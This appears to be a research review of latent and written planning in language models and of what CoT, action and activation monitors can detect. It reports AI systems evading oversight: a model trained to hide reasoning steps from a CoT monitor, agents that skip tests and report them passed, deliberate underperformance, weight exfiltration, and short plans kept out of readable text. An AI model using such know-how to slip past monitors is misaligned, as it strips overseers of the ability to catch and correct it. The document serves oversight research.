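# Latent planning and written plans in language models, and which of them overseers can monitor

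## Two places a plan can be, and what an overseer can read of each

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It has no separate component for planning ahead, but its output often looks planned. For example, the second line of a couplet ends in a rhyme, and a long program runs. Researchers have found plans in two places. Some are in the numbers the network computes to produce each token, which nobody normally reads. Others are in plain text, as an outline or reasoning that the model or its designer writes before the work begins. The location matters to people who must oversee a model and catch its mistakes, cheating or sabotage, because a monitor can react only to what it has access to.

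### From one token to the next

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that it predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The network learns the probability distribution p(next token | all tokens so far). To generate text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token, is called a forward pass.

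Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each position in the text, the network holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within one position. Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so whatever the network has computed at one position stays available at every later one.

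One reason a system that predicts a single token would prepare for later ones is that the right next token sometimes depends on them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" will follow it.

The other reason is that when a prediction is wrong, training adjusts every computation that fed into it, including computations at earlier positions that reached it through attention. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study this effect under the name pre-caching in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. It can fill the activations at one position with information that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones.

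A model can do only a limited amount of preparation in a single pass. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) points out that the network does a fixed amount of processing for each token, however hard the choice. A model that needs more steps than its layers provide has to spread them over several tokens.

### Plans in the activations

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, divide planning into a forward and a backward stage. In forward planning, the model creates a representation at an early position, encoding properties of a goal token that comes later. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. They count planning as successful if the representation causally affects whether the goal token appears and the tokens in between make the goal token more likely. They call planning implicit when the representation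 is in the hidden activations and explicit when it is in the model's output.

Hanna and Ameisen call the implicit kind latent planning and define it causally. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning only if it has a representation of some token or concept t that causes it to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. The same representation must also cause the model to output a context into which t fits. In the bookkeeping example, t is "accountant" and the context is the article "an".

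They have good reason to be this strict. If a model only counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could predict many of its future tokens from its activations, but nobody would call that planning. Hanna and Ameisen also consider the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well form a representation of Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would almost certainly write "is" with or without that representation. This is forward planning without backward planning, so it fails their test.

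An overseer might use a different criterion, because a hidden representation that reliably leads to a harmful last step is worth knowing about even if every earlier step would have been the same without it. It is best to treat the representation's effect on the last step separately from its effect on the earlier steps, since an experiment can establish one without settling the other.

The standard example of latent planning is a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found representations of "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

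### Plans in text

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Older models produced one when a prompt asked for it. Developers now train reasoning models to write long ones, mostly by rewarding the final result and not the text before it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a model can do part of its reasoning in this text. Within a forward pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones. To use a high layer's result in the lower layers, the model must write it as a token and take that token as input. The chain of thought therefore acts as working memory, and any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

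This gives them two reasons to expect a plan in the text. On hard tasks, the model may be unable to succeed without writing out its reasoning, which they call the necessity to think out loud. On easier tasks, it may only tend to do so, which they call a propensity. The propensity is much less reliable, because training could remove it or the model could learn to override it. Even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, and the incriminating part could stay in the activations.

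A model can also write reasoning to support an answer that its activations have already fixed, which is called rationalisation. Maar and colleagues class this as a form of implicit planning, because the answer exists in advance and the written steps lead up to it, much as the words of a verse lead up to the rhyme. A chain of thought may therefore be a plan, or it may be the product of a plan that nobody has seen. Some experimental architectures pass intermediate reasoning along as continuous vectors instead of text. This latent chain of thought gives the model extra steps but leaves nothing for an overseer to read.

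Other written plans come from the software around the model. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the plan-then-execute scaffold, in which a planner, usually a capable language model, turns a user's request into a structured list of steps. An executor, which can be a smaller model or ordinary code, then carries out the steps one by one. Some designs add a human or automatic verifier to check the plan before anything runs. The common alternative, ReAct, has no such list. The model writes a thought, takes an action and receives the result before writing the next thought.

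In the strict version of this scaffold, the software holds the agent to the list. Many agents work under a looser arrangement in which the plan is merely part of their instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, study coding agents of this type, whose task is to repair reported bugs. Their prompt sets out four phases:

- navigate: search for and read the files that bear on the bug
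- reproduce: write new tests that fail on the faulty code
- patch: edit the code to fix the bug
- validate: run those tests again, and write further ones, to check the fix

Liu and colleagues call such a plan "only advisory". Nothing prevents the model from reading two files and going straight to the edit. The term "written plan" therefore covers texts that constrain behaviour to very different degrees, from a list that a program enforces to a paragraph at the top of a prompt that the model may disregard fifty steps later.

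### Tools for reading and changing activations

Anybody can read a written plan. To find a latent one, researchers need instruments, and these differ in how much they can prove.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover information from activations, such as a word that the model will write five tokens later. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes recovered information that the network did not use.

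A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents one recognisable concept, such as a particular word or a rhyme sound. Single neurons rarely work as features because most respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input h and computes a list of features, z = f(W₁h + b₁), in which almost every entry is zero. It then computes W₂z + b₂, an imperfect reconstruction of the layer's output. Because few features are active on any one text, a person can label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

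Steering means changing what a model does by adding a vector to its activations or scaling features up or down. Maar and colleagues build a steering vector by taking the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracting the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They add this vector only at the end of a line, while the model generates the next one. If the next line now ends on a "pain" rhyme, the activations at that position causally influenced a word several tokens away.

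Activation patching also tests whether an activation causes the output, by replacing it with the activation from another run. Lindsey and colleagues did something very similar with features. They gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the features for Texas, and activated features for California that they had identified on a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

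### What a monitor has access to

A monitor is a person, program or model that reads some part of a system's behaviour to detect a problem. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that companies, governments and outside evaluators now commonly use AI models as monitors. How well monitoring can work depends partly on the monitor and partly on how easy the system is to monitor, which is called its monitorability. *Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adopts a definition in which monitorability concerns "particular aspects of a model's actions",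 so a model can be easy to monitor for one kind of misconduct and hard to monitor for another.

What an overseer can learn about a plan also depends on what the monitor may read. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists five sources of oversight signal: behaviour, chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, internal activations, memory architectures and honesty training. The first three correspond to the main types of monitor. An action-only monitor reads the system's actions and outputs. A CoT monitor also reads the reasoning text. An activation monitor reads the internal states, typically with a probe, and only someone who runs the model's weights can operate one.

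| The monitor reads | Couplet | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | The words of the poem so far | Files opened, tests run, code edited |
| Reasoning text as well | Nothing more, if the model writes the poem directly | Notes on what to do next and why |
| Activations | A representation of the rhyme word at the line break | Internal states at every token, including those just before an edit |

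In the coding case, action-only monitoring can still reveal something about the agent's plan, because whoever set up the agent knows its instructed plan and can compare the sequence of actions with it.

Activations are not, strictly speaking, a secret channel, because they are a fixed function of the text the model has processed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves that an observer with all of that text and unlimited computing power would learn nothing more from the activations about what will happen. Activations can still greatly help real monitors, which have limited computing power, because the model has already done the computation. The proof also doesn't apply to a monitor without access to the chain of thought, because that monitor lacks some of the text the model had.

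### Existence, cause and timing

Discussions of planning can easily conflate three questions: whether a plan exists, whether it causes what follows, and whether an overseer can read it in time to act.

Anyone can see that a written plan exists by reading it, but it is harder to tell whether the plan causes the model's behaviour. The coding agent's plan is in the prompt whether or not the agent follows it, and a tidy chain of thought may be a rationalisation. To test for cause, a researcher has to change or remove the text and check whether the behaviour changes too. Even detecting a latent plan takes research, and a successful probe does not settle whether the plan affects behaviour. Steering and patching can settle that, but an experimenter who steers a couplet knows beforehand which word to look for and where, while an overseer of a working agent usually does not.

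In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that a core approach to oversight is to have monitors block an agent's actions before they cause harm. Investigators who reconstruct a plan a week later can explain the incident, but they are too late to prevent it. The monitor must also raise alarms rarely, or people will stop responding to it. False alarms add up quickly over a long task. Gao calculates that if a monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of harmless checks, and a task contains ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

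Gao also tested a probe on an agent that had just received a tool result with malicious instructions planted in it, before the agent took its next step. The probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time, but with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 such cases, and so considers it too small to be conclusive.

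## Theory: why a next-token predictor would look ahead, and how much it can leave unwritten

Training adjusts earlier computations to reduce later errors, so a next-token predictor can learn to prepare for tokens further ahead. Researchers have tried to measure how much it does this, and related theory describes a limit on how long a plan can grow before the model has to write some of it down.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

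By 2024, several teams had shown that a probe could predict later tokens from a model's present activations. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, by Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine, compares two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help predict the next token but will help predict a later one. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones later predictions need, so the model prepares for later tokens without making its next-token predictions worse.

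To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained models that could not pre-cache. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but the training signal can be split by the position where they are used. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j, and θᵢ the parameters as used at position i. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters using the sum of the gradients ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ over all i ≤ j. The terms with i = j improve each position's own prediction. The terms with i < j change the computation at an earlier position to reduce a later error, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues deleted the i < j terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier activations through attention, but training never adjusts those activations to help predict later tokens. If it predicts text almost as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough. The difference in performance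 between the two models, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching matters.

They first built an artificial task that is very hard to do without pre-caching. Each position holds a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the model must output xₙ. When it is on, the model must output sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀). A two-layer transformer struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute and store one at every position, then add up ten stored values when the switch is on. Ordinary training produced this solution, and probes found sin(10xₙ) in the activations at position n, although the answer at that position doesn't depend on it. With p at 0.01, the scaled error was 0.096 for the ordinary model and 1.10 for the myopic one, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. At that setting, a stored sine has a 0.99¹⁰,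 or about 90%, chance of never being useful, so training can make a model prepare for events that rarely happen.

Ordinary language gave a different result. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in models of this size. In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap grew with scale up to the largest model they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of retraining, because they started from Pythia models that had already had ordinary training. All these models are tiny by today's standards, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

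A smaller experiment in the same work is more worrying for an overseer. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers padded with zeros. When they lengthened the padding from five digits to ten, ordinary models improved, reaching 99% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers, while myopic models fell from 39% to 5%. They attribute this to the ordinary model doing useful computation at the padding positions, where anyone reading the text would see only zeros. They suggest that myopic training might make models easier to understand, but the multiplication results show that it can greatly reduce accuracy.

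Latent planning can occur without pre-caching. In the bookkeeping example, representing "accountant" helps the model make the immediate choice of "an", so even myopic training could produce that representation. A small myopia gap is evidence that a model sacrifices little for later tokens, but it does not rule out that the model represents a later word in advance.

### Teacher forcing and the star graph

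Training may fail to teach a model to look ahead, even where doing so would help. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces one such failure to teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training instead of its own output.

Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned with models that never learn to predict the next token accurately. They distinguish this from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate. If a model gets 1% of tokens wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But such a model may have learned a good plan and failed only to carry it out, and software that checks its work and backtracks could correct its errors.

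Their test is a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. For example, a graph might have two arms, 5 → 3 → 7 → 4 and 5 → 8 → 2 → 9. The model receives the six links in random order, together with the start (5) and the goal (4), and must write 5, 3, 7, 4. Both 3 and 8 are linked to the start, and only the far ends of their arms show which is the correct first step. The path is easy to find by working backward from the goal, because only 7 leads to 4 and only 3 leads to 7.

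Under teacher forcing, the model learns to write 7 when it already has 5 and 3 in front of it, so it only has to find the link that starts with 3. It can get from 7 to 4 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first step, from 5 to 3, could still teach it to look ahead.

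It is hard to learn the task from that one token because the model must chain several look-up operations to predict it, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 10⁵ possible combinations, and getting only four steps right doesn't improve the prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under stated assumptions, the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

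The researchers trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with d arms, they were right about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The models could learn the task when the researchers trained them to write the answer in reverse, as 4, 7, 3, 5. On some easier graphs, they could also learn it when the researchers hid the correct answer from their input during training, and they then learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

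Later studies repeated the failure and found more ways around it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models succeed on the star graph when trained to predict several tokens at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% success from training a model to predict its own next internal state. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, since a transformer can represent the solution and learns it under a modified objective. A developer who changes the objective for other reasons, such as speed, could therefore end up with a model that looks further ahead in its activations.

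Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) show in *The Depth Ceiling* that the original failure was not total. They asked only for the first node, so there were no later tokens to cheat on, and trained each model on arms of a single length. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve arms of three nodes, like those in the example above, but not four. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which they could not fine-tune, reached seven from examples in its prompt. These figures are generous because a model passed if it beat guessing by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of arms.

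Models could also carry out longer searches than they could learn from scratch. The large models learned nothing from training on arms of six, seven or eight nodes, yet some models trained on arms of five nodes could solve arms of eight. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps in one forward pass after training on a mixture of short and long problems. The mixture lets a model learn a short search and then extend it. Ordinary text probably contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so the ceiling of five to seven steps may not hold for tasks that are common in training data.

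### Pressure from reinforcement learning

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing also weakens the incentive to plan when predicting ordinary text. If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and favours "a" over "an", the training text still supplies the correct "an" as context for the next prediction. The model incurs a small loss on one token and can still predict "accountant" well.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates a whole text itself and receives a reward for the result, so after writing "a" it has to continue from "a". Hanna and Ameisen think that models trained in this way may face more pressure to plan, because planning badly can lower their reward. They did not test this hypothesis.

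Rewarding a model for its final result plausibly encourages planning, but the planning need not be latent. The reward favours a good plan wherever the model keeps it, and a reasoning model can keep it in the chain of thought. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it usually lets a model put its reasoning into intermediate tokens. The incentive to plan without writing the plan down should be strongest when the model has to answer at once, or when developers penalise long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty could lead a model to leave important steps out of its text.

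### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The case for reading a model's reasoning rests on the fact that, within a forward pass, each layer of a transformer can use only the results of lower layers. In a model with 80 layers, no chain of dependent steps between the prompt and the next token can run through more than 80 layers, however long the prompt is. If the model forms a plan at layer 60, the higher layers can use that plan at every later position, but only 20 layers remain to develop it.

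Each written token allows another pass through all 80 layers, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain of computation up to about 80,000 layers long. Padding, such as the zeros in the multiplication task, lets the model do more work in parallel but does not lengthen the chain.

Korbak and colleagues base an argument for oversight on this. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require long planning, which has to use the chain of thought as working memory. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. If all this holds, a monitor that reads the text should find at least part of any sufficiently elaborate plot.

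Only the layer limit is a fact about the architecture. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, and that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. The layer limit also supports only the claim that models need to think out loud on hard enough tasks, not that they tend to do so when they don't need to. On an easy task, a chain of thought with no sign of misconduct is therefore weak evidence of safety.

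Even reasoning that a model needs may not reveal what the overseer wants to know. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this precise. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property of the output that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another, and a vertical bar means "given". They prove that

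I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The information the reasoning gives about the output is the sum of its information about the property Y and its information about everything else. If the model needs its reasoning to do the task, this total is above zero, but all of it could be about things other than Y. In one of the paper's examples, the chain of thought sets out a correct recursive algorithm, while the monitor is checking whether the program will crash. That may depend on a detail the model settles only when it writes the code.

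They also tested what happens when a model has an incentive to keep necessary reasoning out of its text. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, which models of that size cannot reliably solve without writing out steps. They rewarded it for correct answers, but also for making a monitor expect a wrong one. The model learned to leave steps out and do them in its activations. The monitor then rejected nearly all of the model's reasoning, and the model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. Hiding the work made the model worse at the task, which is the protection we would expect from the argument. However, a version with 7 billion parameters fooled the monitor almost completely and still earned a high reward for the task. This protection seems to weaken as models get better at working without writing out steps.

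### Plans short enough to stay hidden

The layer limit does not stop a model from making short plans without writing them down. An agent that skips a test and reports that the test passed needs perhaps one or two steps of reasoning, well within what the star-graph models did in a single pass. Deciding to give a deliberately weak answer takes just as few. Xu and colleagues read their results as support for monitoring, because models that failed beyond seven or eight hidden steps could solve graphs needing 20 steps once they learned to write the search out, which took only 20 training updates. That is a good reason to expect long searches to appear in text, but not to expect the same of short decisions.

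A long scheme could also consist of many short steps. The argument applies to the model's code, notes to itself and commands as well as its reasoning text, because every token it writes goes back in as input. An agent could work out each next move without writing out its reasoning, using its half-finished program as a record of its progress. A monitor would then have to infer the scheme from the work itself.

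The limit on hidden steps can also change. More layers allow longer chains in principle, although adding layers did not help the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling*. Better training can help a model make fuller use of the layers it already has. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says that frontier models' growing abilities without a chain of thought (CoT) are already casting doubt on the future of CoT monitoring.

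Two changes to the architecture undermine the argument more directly. In a looped model, the activations pass through the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. If an 80-layer model runs all its layers ten times, a hidden chain can be 800 layers long. A latent chain of thought has no fixed limit, because each vector fed back into the first layer allows another pass through all the layers. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words, and suggest studying hybrids that keep part of it readable. With either change, a hard task no longer forces the model to write out any reasoning, though it may still tend to.

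### What activations can add to text

If part of a plan can stay hidden, a monitor with access to activations ought to do better than one that reads only text. Anwar and colleagues prove a version of this for ideal monitors, which know the true probabilities and make the best possible guess about Y. They split the model's reasoning into the text Z_T and the latent activations Z_L, and show that

0 ≤ accuracy with text and activations − accuracy with text alone ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z_L | X, Z_T)).

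The left side holds because an ideal monitor can ignore the activations, so having them cannot lower its accuracy. The right side limits the gain according to how much information the activations add about Y beyond the prompt and text. If they add 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. For a yes-or-no property, the bound stops being useful at 0.125 nats, where it allows a gain of 50 points. No monitor could gain more than that anyway, because the best guess without activations is already right at least half the time.

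In an ordinary transformer, however, the activations are a fixed function of the text so far, so an ideal monitor with all that text could compute them. The information term is then zero, and the two monitors are equally accurate. The same would hold for a latent chain of thought computed without randomness, even though a human overseer would have nothing to read. Ideal monitors can differ in accuracy only if one lacks some of the text, for example because it receives a summary of the reasoning, or if the model has hidden randomness.

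The theorem ignores limits on computation, which real monitors have. The equation 32u + 4 = 3044 determines that u is 95, but a reader who cannot do the division benefits from seeing the answer. Anwar and colleagues use the concept of usable information, which is information that a predictor with limited abilities can exploit, to explain how a CoT monitor can outperform one that reads only the output. The same reasoning applies to activations.

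Monitors' limited ability can also reverse the ranking, because a real monitor may not ignore information that doesn't help it. A probe trained on a few hundred examples may pick up an accidental pattern, and combining its score with a good text monitor's verdict can make the verdict worse. Anwar and colleagues distinguish a text monitor's errors in predicting what the model will do after its reasoning from its errors in recognising misconduct even when given the output. They expect recognition errors to dominate at present, and cite monitors that were distracted by misleading rationalisations or hijacked by instructions planted in the text. A model that monitors itself makes no prediction errors, because the same model produces the continuation, but an overseer who distrusts the model has little reason to rely on its verdict.

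Accuracy is also a poor measure when misconduct is rare. If it occurs in one run in a thousand, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time, and a perfect monitor is only 0.1 percentage points better. So even if a bound shows that access to activations improves accuracy by at most a fraction of a percentage point, a monitor with that access could still catch every case that the text monitor misses.

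## Decoding studies: reading future words from present activations

Activations can help a monitor predict what a model will write if they encode later words in an easily extracted form. To test whether they do, researchers record a model's activations at one position, let the model continue, and train a probe to predict the continuation from the recorded activations.

### Training and scoring a probe

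Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe, which computes softmax(Wh + b) from the activations h at one position and layer. The weights W and constants b produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b, but not the language model, so that the probe gives a high probability to the token the model wrote k positions later. Ma and Rui trained a separate probe for each layer and distance k on 1,000 texts and tested it on 200 others. Their main measure was top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct token is among the probe's five most probable.

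A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Commas and "the" are so common in English text that a probe that ignored the activations and always guessed the most common tokens would often be right. Ma and Rui therefore compare their probes with a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. A bigram model, which also accounts for which tokens tend to follow others, is harder to beat.

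The probe must also be weak enough that its success reflects what the activations represent. Suppose the activations represent Madison Square Garden but not its location. A powerful probe could learn from its training examples that this name tends to precede "New York", and researchers would then attribute the probe's inference to the language model. Linear probes reduce this risk, but they can still learn to associate one word with another.

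### How many tokens ahead

Much of this work builds on *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tried to recover up to four upcoming tokens from the activation at a single position and layer of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Linear probes did poorly. At a middle layer, they predicted the token after next correctly about a quarter of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model.

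Pal and colleagues got much better results by transplanting the activation into a separate run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, so that the model's own upper layers could process it. Accuracy rose above 48% when they optimised an artificial ten-token prompt for this purpose. It was highest for activations from the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the immediate next token peaked at the last layer.

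Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable passages. In the transplant test, the model also received the original tokens up to the one it had to predict. To recover "York", for example, it had both the transplanted activation and the word "New". The linear probes did not receive these extra tokens, so their weaker results are a better guide to what an observer could read directly from the activations.

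Ma and Rui found a similarly short range in the much larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. On general text, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than the word-frequency baseline at any layer. This is a limit on these probes and not necessarily on the models, since a probe with more training data might reach further. For Qwen3-32B, the probe matrix W has about 778 million entries (5,120 × 151,936). The 200 test texts supplied about 21,000 tokens, so 1,000 training texts of similar length would supply only about 105,000.

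How far ahead the activations carry information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) measured how much a model's internal states before it starts writing reveal about its states at later steps. This information dropped off quickly with distance on text from an artificial grammar, but stayed high on path-finding problems, where it was sometimes greater for a later step than for the next one. Training also affects the range. *SEED* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict several tokens from one position's activations, which forces those activations to carry information about all of them.

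### Early plans that change

A probe may also fail at long range because the model changes its plan. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that models do this routinely. On their account, a prompt written by a person differs subtly from the text the model would produce, so the model is unsure at first which continuation fits and relies more on general expectations. As its own text accumulates, it becomes more certain and its plan shifts. An early probe reading would then predict later tokens poorly, even if the model was planning at every step.

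In their first experiment, Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, beginning from 69 different starting values. They then used linear regression to predict later guesses from the models' activations. The share of variation that the regression explained (R²) fell steeply for guesses further ahead in the text. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, however, R² rose as the list grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

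The rise fits the paper's theory, but repetition could also explain it. The models always chose the most probable token, and text generated this way often becomes repetitive. A repeating list becomes easier to predict without any more planning. Each regression in the fixed-distance test also used thousands of activation values to fit only 69 sequences, which makes a high R² easier to obtain.

Their second experiment, which looked only at outputs, gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked them to continue the list. The models' first numbers were often too low, and later ones corrected the error. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, compared with 9.4 when the 64 examples were numbers it had generated itself. Qwen's first numbers did not differ significantly between the drawn and self-generated examples at any of the seven means tested. Yan and colleagues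 acknowledge that they have not shown the same pattern in free text, so it remains a hypothesis for ordinary writing.

### Whole responses and paragraphs

Probes reach further when the target is coarser than an exact token. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six properties of a whole response from activations on the prompt:

- the length of the response
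- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals the model puts in a story
- which multiple-choice option it picks after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim is correct

In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes beat random guessing on all six properties. They were less accurate, but still beat guessing, when Dong and colleagues trained them on one set of prompts and tested them on another of the same kind. Within a model family, the probes did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues also measured the probes' accuracy through the response for two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of an answer. It was high at the start, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end.

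They also asked models to state how many tokens an answer would take before giving it. The estimates from models without instruction training barely correlated with the actual lengths, and those from instruction-trained models were only slightly better. The probes did far better than either. An overseer who asks a model what it is about to do may therefore miss information that its activations contain. The model need not be concealing anything, since it may be unable to put such information into words.

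However, random guessing is a weak baseline for some of these properties. A reader can expect a fairly long answer to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?", and harder maths problems usually take more steps. A predictor that reads only the prompt would be a fairer baseline and would show how much information the activations add.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph of a text from the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, at the break before that paragraph. One method transplants the activations into an almost empty prompt and has the model generate text from there. The other uses a linear map to convert the activations into a numerical summary of a paragraph, which a separate decoder turns into text. For comparison, they gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph and had it generate the rest.

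| What produced the paragraph | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Almost empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted activations | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from activations | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were thus about as informative as five tokens of the paragraph. The linear map produced text in the same or a related field 76% of the time, but matched the original's supporting facts only 3% of the time. Transplanting matched the subject less often, at 43%, but the facts more often, at 15%. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole response before it began, they recovered the general subject about half the time, but little detail.

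They also tested when the next topic becomes readable, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics. Text decoded from activations just before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. This rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Earlier preparation may be unnecessary, because if the prompt names both topics, attention can retrieve the second one when the model starts writing about it. An overseer reading these activations would get little warning of a change of subject.

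### Rhymes at the line break

A model can benefit from preparing earlier when it writes a couplet, because the first line restricts how the second can end. Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained probes to predict the rhyme word from activations at various positions.

The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. At that distance, the general-text probes were no more accurate than the baseline, but probes at the line break were far more accurate. They also beat probes within the second line, which were closer to the rhyme. The information was therefore concentrated at the end of the first line and did not simply build up as the rhyme approached.

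This concentration increased with model size. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate a probe was at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap at any layer grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

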